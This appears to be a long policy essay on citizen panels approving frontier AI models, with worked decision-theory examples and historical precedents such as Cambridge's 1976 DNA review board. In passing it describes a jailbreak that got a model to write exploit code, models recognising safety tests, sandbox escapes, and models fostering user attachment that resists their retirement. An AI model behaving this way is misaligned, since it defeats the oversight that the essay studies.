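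OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got 15 days, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) explained that it had since made newer models warmer and added more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users revolted again. This time OpenAI went ahead, completing the withdrawal 190 days after its first attempt the previous August.

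OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its products, and it had time to wait. A panel that wanted to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous could meet the same resistance but not have 190 days to wait. Some panel members might be attached to the model themselves. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

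### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the government shut down the model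 over a technique that gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was defending its own suspended product, and officials had to act before anyone had run those comparisons.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* because access returned the next day.

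A suspension like this is a fairly low-risk way to correct a doubtful approval, because the developer can switch the model back on if the danger turns out to be small. But people could keep whatever they had obtained in the first three days, including knowledge of any flaws they had found in other people's software. A competitor could have collected Fable 5's answers and trained its own model on them. The suspension may also have made some organisations less safe, because they lost access to Mythos 5 while using it to repair their software.

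Businesses had barely begun to depend on the model when the order came. Even so, the law firm Steptoe warned that teams which had standardised on a single model had now seen that it could become unavailable without warning, for an unknown length of time. The same order a year later would have interrupted far more work. Businesses can protect themselves by using several suppliers, which would also make it easier for a panel to withdraw any one model.

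Someone also has to decide when a flaw is serious enough to justify withdrawal. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for this, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The technique that led to the suspension would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A panel could set the score that should trigger a suspension when it approves a release, before anyone depends on the model.

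### Published weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them on an anonymous internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, so weights approved only for selected researchers remained in public circulation.

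Governments can do little more than companies to undo the release of a model's weights. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so anyone with suitable hardware could still run the model, in Italy or elsewhere.

The developer also can't repair a model after publishing it. To block the technique Amazon had found, Anthropic added a filter on its own servers, but anyone running a published model can leave out any filter. A little extra training can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. If researchers discover two years later that the model can help make a pathogen, every copy will still have that ability.

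This permanence also has advantages. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its admirers could have kept the model, and no government order can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own machines. Hugging Face also fell back on an open model during the July attack. A panel might reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risk for a particular model, especially an older one whose abilities are already common.

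A panel can reverse a refusal to publish a model's weights at any time. If it refuses this year, it can approve publication next year, after a year's evidence from use on the developer's own servers. The delay leaves users dependent on the developer for another year. If the panel approves this year and turns out to be wrong, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The value of waiting

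Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, who used the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Arrow and Fisher's version is called quasi-option value to distinguish it from other uses of "option value". OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and uses the example of a forest that farmers could clear.

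Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest would be worth 100 if cleared for farmland. If left standing, it is equally likely to be worth 160, because it contains valuable plants, or 20, because it doesn't, and nobody yet knows which. Its expected value is therefore 90, so an owner who must decide today clears it.

Now suppose the owner can wait for a survey. If the forest turns out to be worth 160, the owner keeps it. If it turns out to be worth 20, the owner clears it and gets 100. The average of 160 and 100 is 130, so waiting is worth 30 more than clearing today. In general, if F is the known value of the farmland and K the unknown value of the forest,

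option value = E[max(F, K)] − max(F, E[K])

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the survey, 130, and the second is the best result of choosing now, 100. The calculation assumes that the owner is indifferent to risk, so the advantage of waiting comes entirely from being able to act on the information.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that decision-makers who replace an uncertain quantity with its average, as the first owner did, favour the irreversible choice too much. They add that the irreversible choice can still be right. For example, if the survey cost 40, the owner should clear the forest today. People seem to grasp the principle without the mathematics. In Rauchs and Willinger's (1996) *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, subjects made a series of investment choices, and those who expected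 more information later took less irreversible positions at first, as Henry's theory predicts.

The argument for waiting depends on how the information arrives. A botanist can survey a forest without cutting it down, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, which they call dependent learning. They conclude that the case for some development is stronger when only development can produce the information. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the first small step yields what the owner needs to know.

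Researchers can learn some things about frontier AI without training the next large model, by improving tests, studying existing products and experimenting on small models. But a panel that refused every training run would never learn how people would misuse the next one.

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree largely over this point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption then generally looks better, because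 it reveals problems sooner, and better still if society can reverse it.

Gans's reasoning fits the bad GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days of its launch. His reasoning is much weaker for published weights, or for harm that continues after a model is withdrawn, such as an epidemic.

A step-by-step approach has option value only under three conditions, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) lists in a model of how companies adopt AI. There must be a credible right to choose later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a later decision that matters. The same conditions would apply to a panel. If it approved a limited release, sunk costs and dependence could make its right to refuse the next stage less credible, and theft of the weights could remove the limit on losses.

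### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect the choice between approval points. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a planned model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, mass use will bring a benefit of 10. If it is harmful, mass use will cause harm of 200. Before training, the panel has no evidence that would tell it which kind of model it will get. Approving everything in advance would be worth

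0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 = −11

so a panel that decides only before training refuses, and scores 0.

A panel that lets training go ahead can decide at release, using test results. Suppose it would then stop 70 per cent of harmful models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A panel that waits until the decision on wider access has better evidence, so suppose it would stop 95 per cent of harmful models and 5 per cent of safe ones. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models.

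| Outcome | Decision at release | Decision at expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and approved | 810 | 855 |
| Safe but stopped | 90 | 45 |
| Harmful and stopped | 70 | 95 |
| Harmful but approved | 30 | 5 |

Stopping a harmful model prevents only the harm that hasn't happened yet. A harmful model that the panel approves does harm of 200. If 5 per cent of that harm has happened by release and 20 per cent by expansion, a model stopped at release has done harm of 10, and one stopped at expansion has done harm of 40. Each line below starts with the benefit of the safe models, then subtracts the harm from models approved by mistake and the harm the other harmful models did before the panel stopped them.

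Release: 0.81 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 − 0.07 × 10 = 8.1 − 6 − 0.7 = 1.4

Expansion: 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 200 − 0.095 × 40 = 8.55 − 1 − 3.8 = 3.75

In this case, expansion is the best point for the panel to decide, because the better evidence available by then is worth more than the extra harm that happens while it waits.

If harm comes earlier, with 40 per cent done by release and 80 per cent by expansion, a harmful model stopped at release has done harm of 80, and one stopped at expansion has done 160.

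Release: 8.1 − 6 − 0.07 × 80 = 2.1 − 5.6 = −3.5

Expansion: 8.55 − 1 − 0.095 × 160 = 7.55 − 15.2 = −7.65

Refusing before training is now the best option, with a value of 0. Deciding at expansion is now the worst of the three, although the evidence available then is as good as before.

The harm done before a decision could come from internal use, theft or a model's escape. A share of 5 per cent can mean that every harmful model does 5 per cent of its damage before the panel meets, or that there is a one-in-20 chance of all the damage happening by then, and the expected value is the same either way. With these numbers, deciding at release is better than refusing outright if less than 15 per cent of the harm has happened by then, and deciding at expansion is better than refusing if the share is below about 40 per cent.

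Much of the dispute over when to decide is about these shares. Someone who agrees with Andrea Miotti about superintelligence would estimate the share at release to be close to 100 per cent, while someone who thinks the main danger is criminals misusing a public chatbot would estimate it to be close to zero. Nobody has measured either share for a frontier model.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation leaves out the cost of training. If training costs 2, the value of deciding at release falls from 1.4 to −0.6, and the value of deciding at expansion falls from 3.75 to 1.75. A panel meeting at release would still do best to approve any model that passed the tests, because the 2 would already have been spent.

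It also assumes that the panel always acts on the evidence. Suppose that by the time of expansion so many people depend on the model that the panel refuses in only four out of five cases where the evidence supports refusal. The value of deciding at expansion then drops from 3.75 to 0.8. Despite the better evidence available by then, this is less than the value of deciding at release, provided the panel still follows the evidence at release.

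The size of the worst harm matters even more. If it were 1,000 instead of 200, refusing before training would be best even when harm comes late. This is true for any harm above about 356, because the damage from the few harmful models that escape detection, together with the early damage from the others, then outweighs all the benefits. People who fear human extinction may reject any finite number for the worst harm. If the chance of a model being harmful were below about 5 per cent, approving it without evidence would be better than refusing it, though testing it first could still be better.

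The panel would also have only estimates of the chance of harm and the accuracy of the tests. If the model recognises tests, the true detection rate could be far below 70 per cent. Refusal might not score 0 either, because another developer could build a similar model that causes the same harm or brings the same benefit. A panel could also meet at more than one of the three points.

The example also treats a refusal before training as permanent, although a panel can reverse it. Suppose that a year of research on smaller models made the release tests as accurate as the evidence from limited access, while still only 5 per cent of the harm happened by release. Training a year later and deciding at release would then be worth

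8.55 − 1 − 0.095 × 10 = 6.6

That is 2.85 more than the best result from training today, so the panel should refuse now if the loss from a year's delay is smaller than that. It is uncertain whether the research would improve the tests that much.

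## What could a part-time, randomly selected panel judge at each point?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a panel could act on test results as well as any expert. But real members have jobs and families, and many know little about AI when they are invited. How well they could judge a frontier model depends on how much time they have and how much of the decision requires technical knowledge.

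### How long panels usually meet

Public authorities in 28 OECD member countries ran 716 panels drawn by lottery between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 members in total, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed the cases up to 2019 for the OECD, found that panels met for 3.7 full days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* gives averages for each type of panel, and four types appear below.

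| Type of panel | Members | Meeting days | First to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
| Consensus conference, often on new technology | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks |
| Ongoing panel | 32 | 11 | 2 years |

The figures for citizens' assemblies come from only six cases, and the figures for ongoing panels come from two. One of these panels advised the city of Toronto on planning from 2015 to 2017. Its 28 members trained for four days and then met for 11 full days over two years.

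Organisers also need time before the first meeting to write the reading material and find speakers. This preparation took 12 weeks or more in about half the cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data. Recruiting members by a two-stage lottery takes three to eight weeks, but organisers can do it at the same time.

### The hours it would take to approve every model

From the start of June to mid-November 2026, Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is six models in five and a half months, or about 13 a year, from just two companies and not counting their other releases.

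An average citizens' jury sits for about 29 hours, at seven hours a day. A frontier model comes with a long and technical dossier, so suppose the panel needs about twice as long, or 60 hours. Thirteen models would then take

13 × 60 = 780 hours a year

which is 15 hours a week, or about two full days every week of the year. The Toronto panel met for about 39 hours a year after its training, a twentieth as much.

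A separate panel for each model would spread the work among more people. But if each panel took 12 weeks to prepare and then met for 6.6 weeks, four or five would be preparing or meeting at once. Each model would wait more than four months for a decision unless the organisers started before the model was finished. Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 within about five months, so a panel could still be considering one version when the next was released.

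If a compute threshold decided which training runs needed approval, the panel's workload would depend heavily on how legislators defined that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year. The table converts the median forecasts into new models per year and into weekly hours for a panel that spends 60 hours on each model.

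| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 models, 37 hours a week | 17 models, 20 hours | 15 models, 17 hours |
| 2027 | 40 models, 46 hours | 23 models, 27 hours | 16 models, 18 hours |
| 2028 | 48 models, 55 hours | 34 models, 39 hours | 15 models, 17 hours |

Under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, serving on the panel would already be close to a full-time job. Under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would be by 2028. These forecasts are very uncertain. Kumar and Manning forecast a total of between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one,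 so a panel that approved releases would face more decisions. But both forecasts include models from all over the world, and no American or European panel would decide on a model offered only in China.

The right-hand column stays roughly level because the threshold rises with the largest run. A narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest run, would cover only six to eight models a year, which would take about eight hours a week. But a model would drop out of the band when competitors build bigger ones, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else.

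Judging expansions of access would take a panel far more time. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took at least a dozen of the steps described earlier, such as opening a new tier of customers. Under the doubling rule from the section on wider access, a model that grew from 50 to 5,000 organisations would need seven approvals. If 13 models each grew that much, the panel would face 91 decisions, which would take 637 hours at one seven-hour day each. New tools, price cuts and looser filters would add to this.

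Few people could serve on a panel two days a week all year. In 2025 the organisers of a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 people, and only 177 of them, or 2.5 per cent, said they were willing and available for four days (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026, from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne). Even with good pay, a year-long panel would probably attract mainly retired people and those whose employers would give them the time off. Quotas could balance the volunteers by age and education, but the volunteers would still have more free time than most people.

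### Panels that have already discussed AI

The Swiss assembly had 40 members, who met over two weekends in November 2025. They heard from experts and politicians on the first weekend, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Nobody asked the members to assess a particular model, and none of their proposals concerned one.

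The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence was more specific, because it considered systems built on browsing histories, health records, images of faces and government data. Its 40 members, randomly selected from the adult population, met by video for eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that the members recognised benefits and risks in each use. They were more inclined to blame harm from AI on its developers and the organisations that deploy it than on the people who use it, and most wanted government agencies and courts to decide who is responsible.

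Taiwan's 2024 assembly dealt with one kind of harm, fraudulent online ads that used deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people). According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas, then chose 447 people to represent the population. They deliberated at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the other nine.

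A jury in Brussels came closest to judging a single system, though an imaginary one. About 20 residents discussed AI software that would decide which homes receive electricity during a shortage. They ranked types of household and values, and listed the conditions the software would have to meet. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes it as one of very few juries, perhaps the only one, on a particular AI technology under development. But the organisers used a method from ethics that assumes the technology will be introduced and focuses on how to guide it. This leaves out whether the technology should be used at all, which is the main question for a panel with the power to refuse.

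The People's Panel for AI, a British pilot scheme, considered real products. Its members trained for two days, then spent four sessions questioning businesses and researchers who pitched their ideas. They had volunteered after roadshows in community centres, so they were not a random sample, and they only advised the businesses. None of these five panels had to approve or reject a real system while its developer waited.

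The size of a panel matters more when it has to say yes or no. Suppose that 55 per cent of the public would approve a certain model after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 40 would still have about a three in ten chance of falling short of the 21 votes needed to approve it. With 447 members, as in Taiwan, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Deliberation would change these numbers, since members influence one another. But small panels would sometimes treat two similar models differently by chance, and the company whose model was rejected would have good reason to complain.

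### Can lay people handle technical evidence?

Courts have faced this problem with juries. In 1980 a US federal appeals court held that the right to a fair process guarantees "a comprehending factfinder", so some civil cases may be too complex for a jury. In The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier lists the court's three signs of such a case: its size, the difficulty of its concepts and the difficulty of separating its issues. He expects lawsuits about generative AI to have all three, and a dossier on a frontier model probably would too.

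Frazier recommends juries of people with relevant expertise, which have a long history. In 1394 a jury of cooks and fishmongers tried a man accused of selling bad food, and judges in Delaware can still order a special jury for a complex civil case. But a panel of AI specialists would not represent the public, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Few courts have followed the 1980 ruling, and Frazier presents no evidence on how well ordinary jurors cope.

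The classic evidence is *The American Jury* (1966), for which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. The judges agreed with the jury in 78 per cent of trials, and disagreed no more often in those they considered difficult. Jurors therefore seem to follow the evidence about as well as judges do. This is only modest reassurance about a panel judging AI, because agreement with a judge doesn't prove that either was right, and few trials at the time depended on evidence as technical as a model's test results.

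People also learn during deliberation, though it is less clear how much. At a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after a weekend of briefing and discussion, and participants usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards. The only evidence of learning from the AI assemblies is the members' own impressions. By the end of the American assembly, nearly all members felt able to explain what AI is and does, but they would need to understand much more to notice that a developer had chosen a test that made its model look good.

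Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research which found that diverse groups decide better than uniform groups of experts, because their members notice different things. The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, is the mathematical version of this idea. If 51 people decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. If a misleading question lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 7 per cent.

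Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent judgements, but panel members who hear the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes. If the briefer wrongly tells them that a safeguard has held, 51 members will be no more likely to notice than five. Extra members add little on a technical question that nobody in the room can check. They add more when they bring knowledge of their own, such as how a hospital copes when its computers fail or what teenagers ask a chatbot at night.

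### Questions of fact and questions of value

The Kettering Foundation, which studies democracy, has a test for whether an issue suits public deliberation (reproduced in Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė). Suitable issues are of broad concern and require people to make a choice with no clearly right answer. Unsuitable ones are purely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. Approving a frontier model has features of both. The choice is difficult and of wide concern, but the panel must say yes or no, much of the evidence is technical, and the developer is in a hurry.

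Separating the two kinds of question helps. Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit of B, a harmful one would cause harm of H, and the chance that this model is harmful is p. Approval is worth more than refusal if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + r), where r = H / B

Evaluators should estimate the probability p, which is a question of fact, but the ratio r is largely a value judgement. It is the number of safe models whose benefits the panel would give up to avoid one harmful model. If the panel sets r at 20, it should approve any model whose chance of being harmful is below about 4.8 per cent. If it sets r at 100, the limit is about 1 per cent. Evaluators have no special authority over r, because technical knowledge of a model does not settle how bad an epidemic would be compared with a year's delay to a useful medicine.

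The formula also doesn't show who bears the harm. A company's customers receive most of the early benefits of a new coding model, while a hospital that has never bought it may suffer an attack it makes possible. Two models with the same r can divide benefits and harm very differently, and people chosen to match the population are well placed to judge which division is fair.

Some questions fall between fact and value. Suppose one evaluator estimates p at 0.5 per cent and another at 3 per cent. If r is 20, a panel would approve on either estimate. If r is 100, it would approve on the lower estimate and refuse on the higher, so it would have to decide whom to believe. Jurors do this when expert witnesses contradict each other. They can ask who pays each expert, whose earlier predictions came true, and who answered the other side's objections. These are sensible checks, although an expert can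 pass all of them and still be wrong.

The tests also involve value judgements. METR's low and high time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR counted cheating, and statistics can't settle which figure to use for a safety decision. The choice depends on whether it is worse to underestimate a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one, and a panel could decide that before seeing any results.

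### The three approval points

The table gives one question that a panel could answer at each approval point and one that it could not.

| Approval point | A question for the panel | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Is this model's purpose worth a risk that nobody can estimate well, from a developer with this record? | Which dangerous abilities will the model have? |
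| First release | Is the remaining risk acceptable, given who will benefit and who could be hurt? | Did the model behave well because it is safe, or because it recognised the tests? |
| Wider access | Has the developer met the conditions of the last stage, and do the reported harms justify another? | How often will new users cause a failure too rare to have happened yet? |

Experts can't reliably answer the questions in the right-hand column either. The gap between lay people and experts is unusually small before training, because even a company's chief scientist doesn't know what the next model will be able to do. Panel members could still judge the parts of the developer's dossier that need no forecast, such as the model's purpose and the company's past record.

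Lay people cannot inspect the developer's security themselves, so a panel would need specialists to tell it whether the containment is sound and how sure they are. With so little evidence about the model itself, members might also fall back on their general feelings about AI. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 37 per cent of respondents felt positive about AI, 31 per cent negative and about 30 per cent neutral. With opinion so evenly divided, a decision on a training run could depend on which people the lottery chose.

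At first release, the panel would have much more evidence but would need the most help to interpret it. Some findings need little explanation, such as that experts took six hours to get round a model's safeguards. Others mislead without context. For example, the fall in sandbox escapes from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 looks like progress until members learn how Anthropic set up the test and that the newer model suspected more often that it was being tested. Members could learn this in an afternoon, but they could not work out how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The evaluators don't know either, and the panel should ask them to say so plainly.

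A panel could still decide whether to accept that uncertainty. It might do so for a model that writes better prose, but not for one that can break into company networks. To decide, members need to understand what would happen if the optimists were wrong, but not how a classifier works.

When a developer asks for wider access, more of the evidence concerns ordinary events, which lay people can judge well. Witnesses could include a company whose harmless requests the model refused, a cyber defender who used it to repair software and a fraud victim. Members could check the developer's record against the conditions they had set. Their intuition would be least reliable about rare disasters. A briefer can explain the rule of three in a minute, but members may still find it hard to refuse a popular product because of a disaster that has never happened.

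### Who briefs the panel

Members rely on what they hear, so whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of power. In most of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, the organising team chose the experts and the reading material. Members had the right to ask for further information or invite their own speakers in only 35 per cent of cases. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to run the Brussels jury, admit that the choice of material for the members' information folder was somewhat arbitrary.

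The Swiss assembly is a useful example because its organisers took neutrality seriously. EPFL's AI centre convened and partly funded it, and a professor from the centre was the main expert speaker. An independent association designed and led the discussions. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients, and on average their view of AI became more favourable during the assembly. The members may have learned that AI is more useful than they had thought, and research funding is an obvious proposal for such a group. But without a second group that heard from different speakers, nobody can tell how much the choice of speaker mattered.

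This problem would be worse for frontier models, because developers hold most of the evidence and most evaluators need their permission to see it. One remedy would be to have the evidence contested in front of the panel, with a public body paying an evaluator to argue against approval. The panel could also see the dissent that OpenAI's safety procedure requires for training runs, and members could call witnesses themselves. According to the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a team at arm's length from the authority should run the process, and members should meet for at least four full days. Hearing both sides reveals where experts disagree. It doesn't protect the panel from a mistake that all the experts share, but a panel of experts would not be protected from it either.

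### Secret evidence

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually publish everything the members read, so outsiders can check whether the briefing was fair. A panel on frontier models couldn't publish everything, because some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors.

Large panels are also more likely to leak secrets. Suppose each person who sees a secret document has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5 per cent with five readers and 33 per cent with 40. A developer could use this to argue that the panel should see only a summary, which the developer would write.

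A small group of members could read the original documents and tell the others whether the summary is fair. They wouldn't need much technical skill to notice that a summary leaves out an unfavourable result. The other members would have to trust them, as the public trusts a jury that hears part of a trial in closed court. For the most dangerous details, such as steps of a biological test, an independent scientist could read the original instead and check that it supports the stated conclusion.

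### Persuasion by interested parties

A lottery gives some protection against lobbying, because nobody knows in advance who the members will be. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė point out that open consultations tend to attract the groups with most to lose, which a random draw avoids. The protection weakens once the members' names are known, especially if they serve for a year and repeatedly decide on the same few companies. A developer that expects to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a refusal could afford to study each member's opinions and advertise in their home towns. Panels that sit only once are harder to influence, but each new panel has to learn the subject from scratch.

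*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power an organisation gives a democratic process. At level 1 the process only informs the company's decision. At level 2 its decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 its decision is binding, and at level 4 a binding process starts automatically whenever a set condition is met. A panel that had to approve every large run or release would be at level 4. The paper's own example of a company's release decisions is at level 2. The paper warns that it is risky to give a process more power before its members are well informed and it can resist manipulation. By that standard, no AI panel held so far has shown that it could be trusted with a binding decision, because no company had enough at stake to try to manipulate one.

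Members may also have a personal stake in the decision. Some will own shares in AI companies through a pension fund, and others will fear for their jobs. In the Swiss survey, 34 per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would replace or deeply change their work within five years. A court would exclude a juror with a direct stake in the case, but excluding everyone whose job AI might affect would leave a panel that no longer resembled the public. Organisers could exclude people with large or direct holdings, ask the rest to declare their interests, and rely on random selection to balance the remaining hopes and fears.

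The developer's products could also influence members directly. In the same survey, 70 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. A member struggling with a long dossier at home might well ask an assistant to explain it, and that assistant could be made by the company seeking approval or by a competitor. The Swiss members deliberated without AI. Organisers could ask an approval panel to do the same during meetings, but they could hardly enforce this at home, so they would have to provide a human expert for members to call between sessions.

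## What happened when lay people decided at different stages of other technologies?

No panel on AI has yet had to approve or stop a real system. Lay people have had that kind of influence over genetic engineering and nuclear power, at stages ranging from experiments that had not begun to a power station ready to switch on. Only two of the bodies described here, in South Australia and South Korea, were chosen by lottery. A city official chose the members in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the whole electorate voted in Austria. Elected politicians decided in Finland, and all Swiss voters may have the final say on a nuclear waste site in about 2031.

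### Cambridge, 1976–77: experiments not yet begun

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They hoped this technique, recombinant DNA, would yield cheap medicines and a better understanding of disease. Some also feared that an experiment might create a new germ, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest work. Berger (1978) pointed out in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* that nobody can destroy or recall a new organism once it has left the laboratory.

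The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, published safety guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, the kind used in biological warfare research. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH grants, and the only penalty was losing the grant.

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory when a local weekly ran an alarming story about it, and crowds filled two city council hearings. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

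Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that Sullivan considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens but feared a "debating society". He rejected a board of scientists because he thought few would come without preconceived views. He picked nine residents who had been active in city life, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), the chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members.

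The City of Cambridge (1976) asked the board whether P3 research in the city might harm public health. Members could request the universities' laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. They had two months but took more than four. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and activists who opposed it.

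In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, under stricter rules than the NIH's. The most important addition was that P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria, called EK2, that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Laboratories also had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, test the modified bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were living in workers' intestines.

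On 7 February 1977 the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban and passed the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited any experiment too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. It set a fine of $200 a day and let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules. It created a standing committee to review every research proposal and visit the laboratories.

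Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said it had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, agreed that the board's work was good. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, his one reservation was that the board's rules for P3 laboratories would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. The board's acting head replied that the extra precaution would give researchers little trouble.

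The delay also held up little research. The council twice extended the moratorium, which lasted about seven months in all, but Harvard's new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977. Only MIT had P3 laboratories that sat idle.

Sheldon Krimsky, a policy academic on the board, wrote afterwards that members had noticed how often scientists' assurances rested on analogy, assumption or a small amount of data. Park and Thacher credit dissenting scientists and technicians in Cambridge, who were willing to contradict Harvard and the NIH in public, with helping them notice. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, says that almost all of the debate concerned accidental release and that deliberate misuse was ignored.

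In November 1980 the council recalled the board to consider whether companies should manufacture products with the technique (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The earlier approval of research had not settled the question of commercial use. The rules for companies were stricter than those for universities, but they did not drive the companies away. The biotechnology firm Biogen opened a facility in the city in 1983, and 130 firms now hold permits there (Cambridge Day, 2026). Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on the research.

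Nobody has linked any public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since. This is reassuring about the technology, but it is little help in assessing the board's judgement, because laboratories that never had to follow Cambridge's extra rules have the same record.

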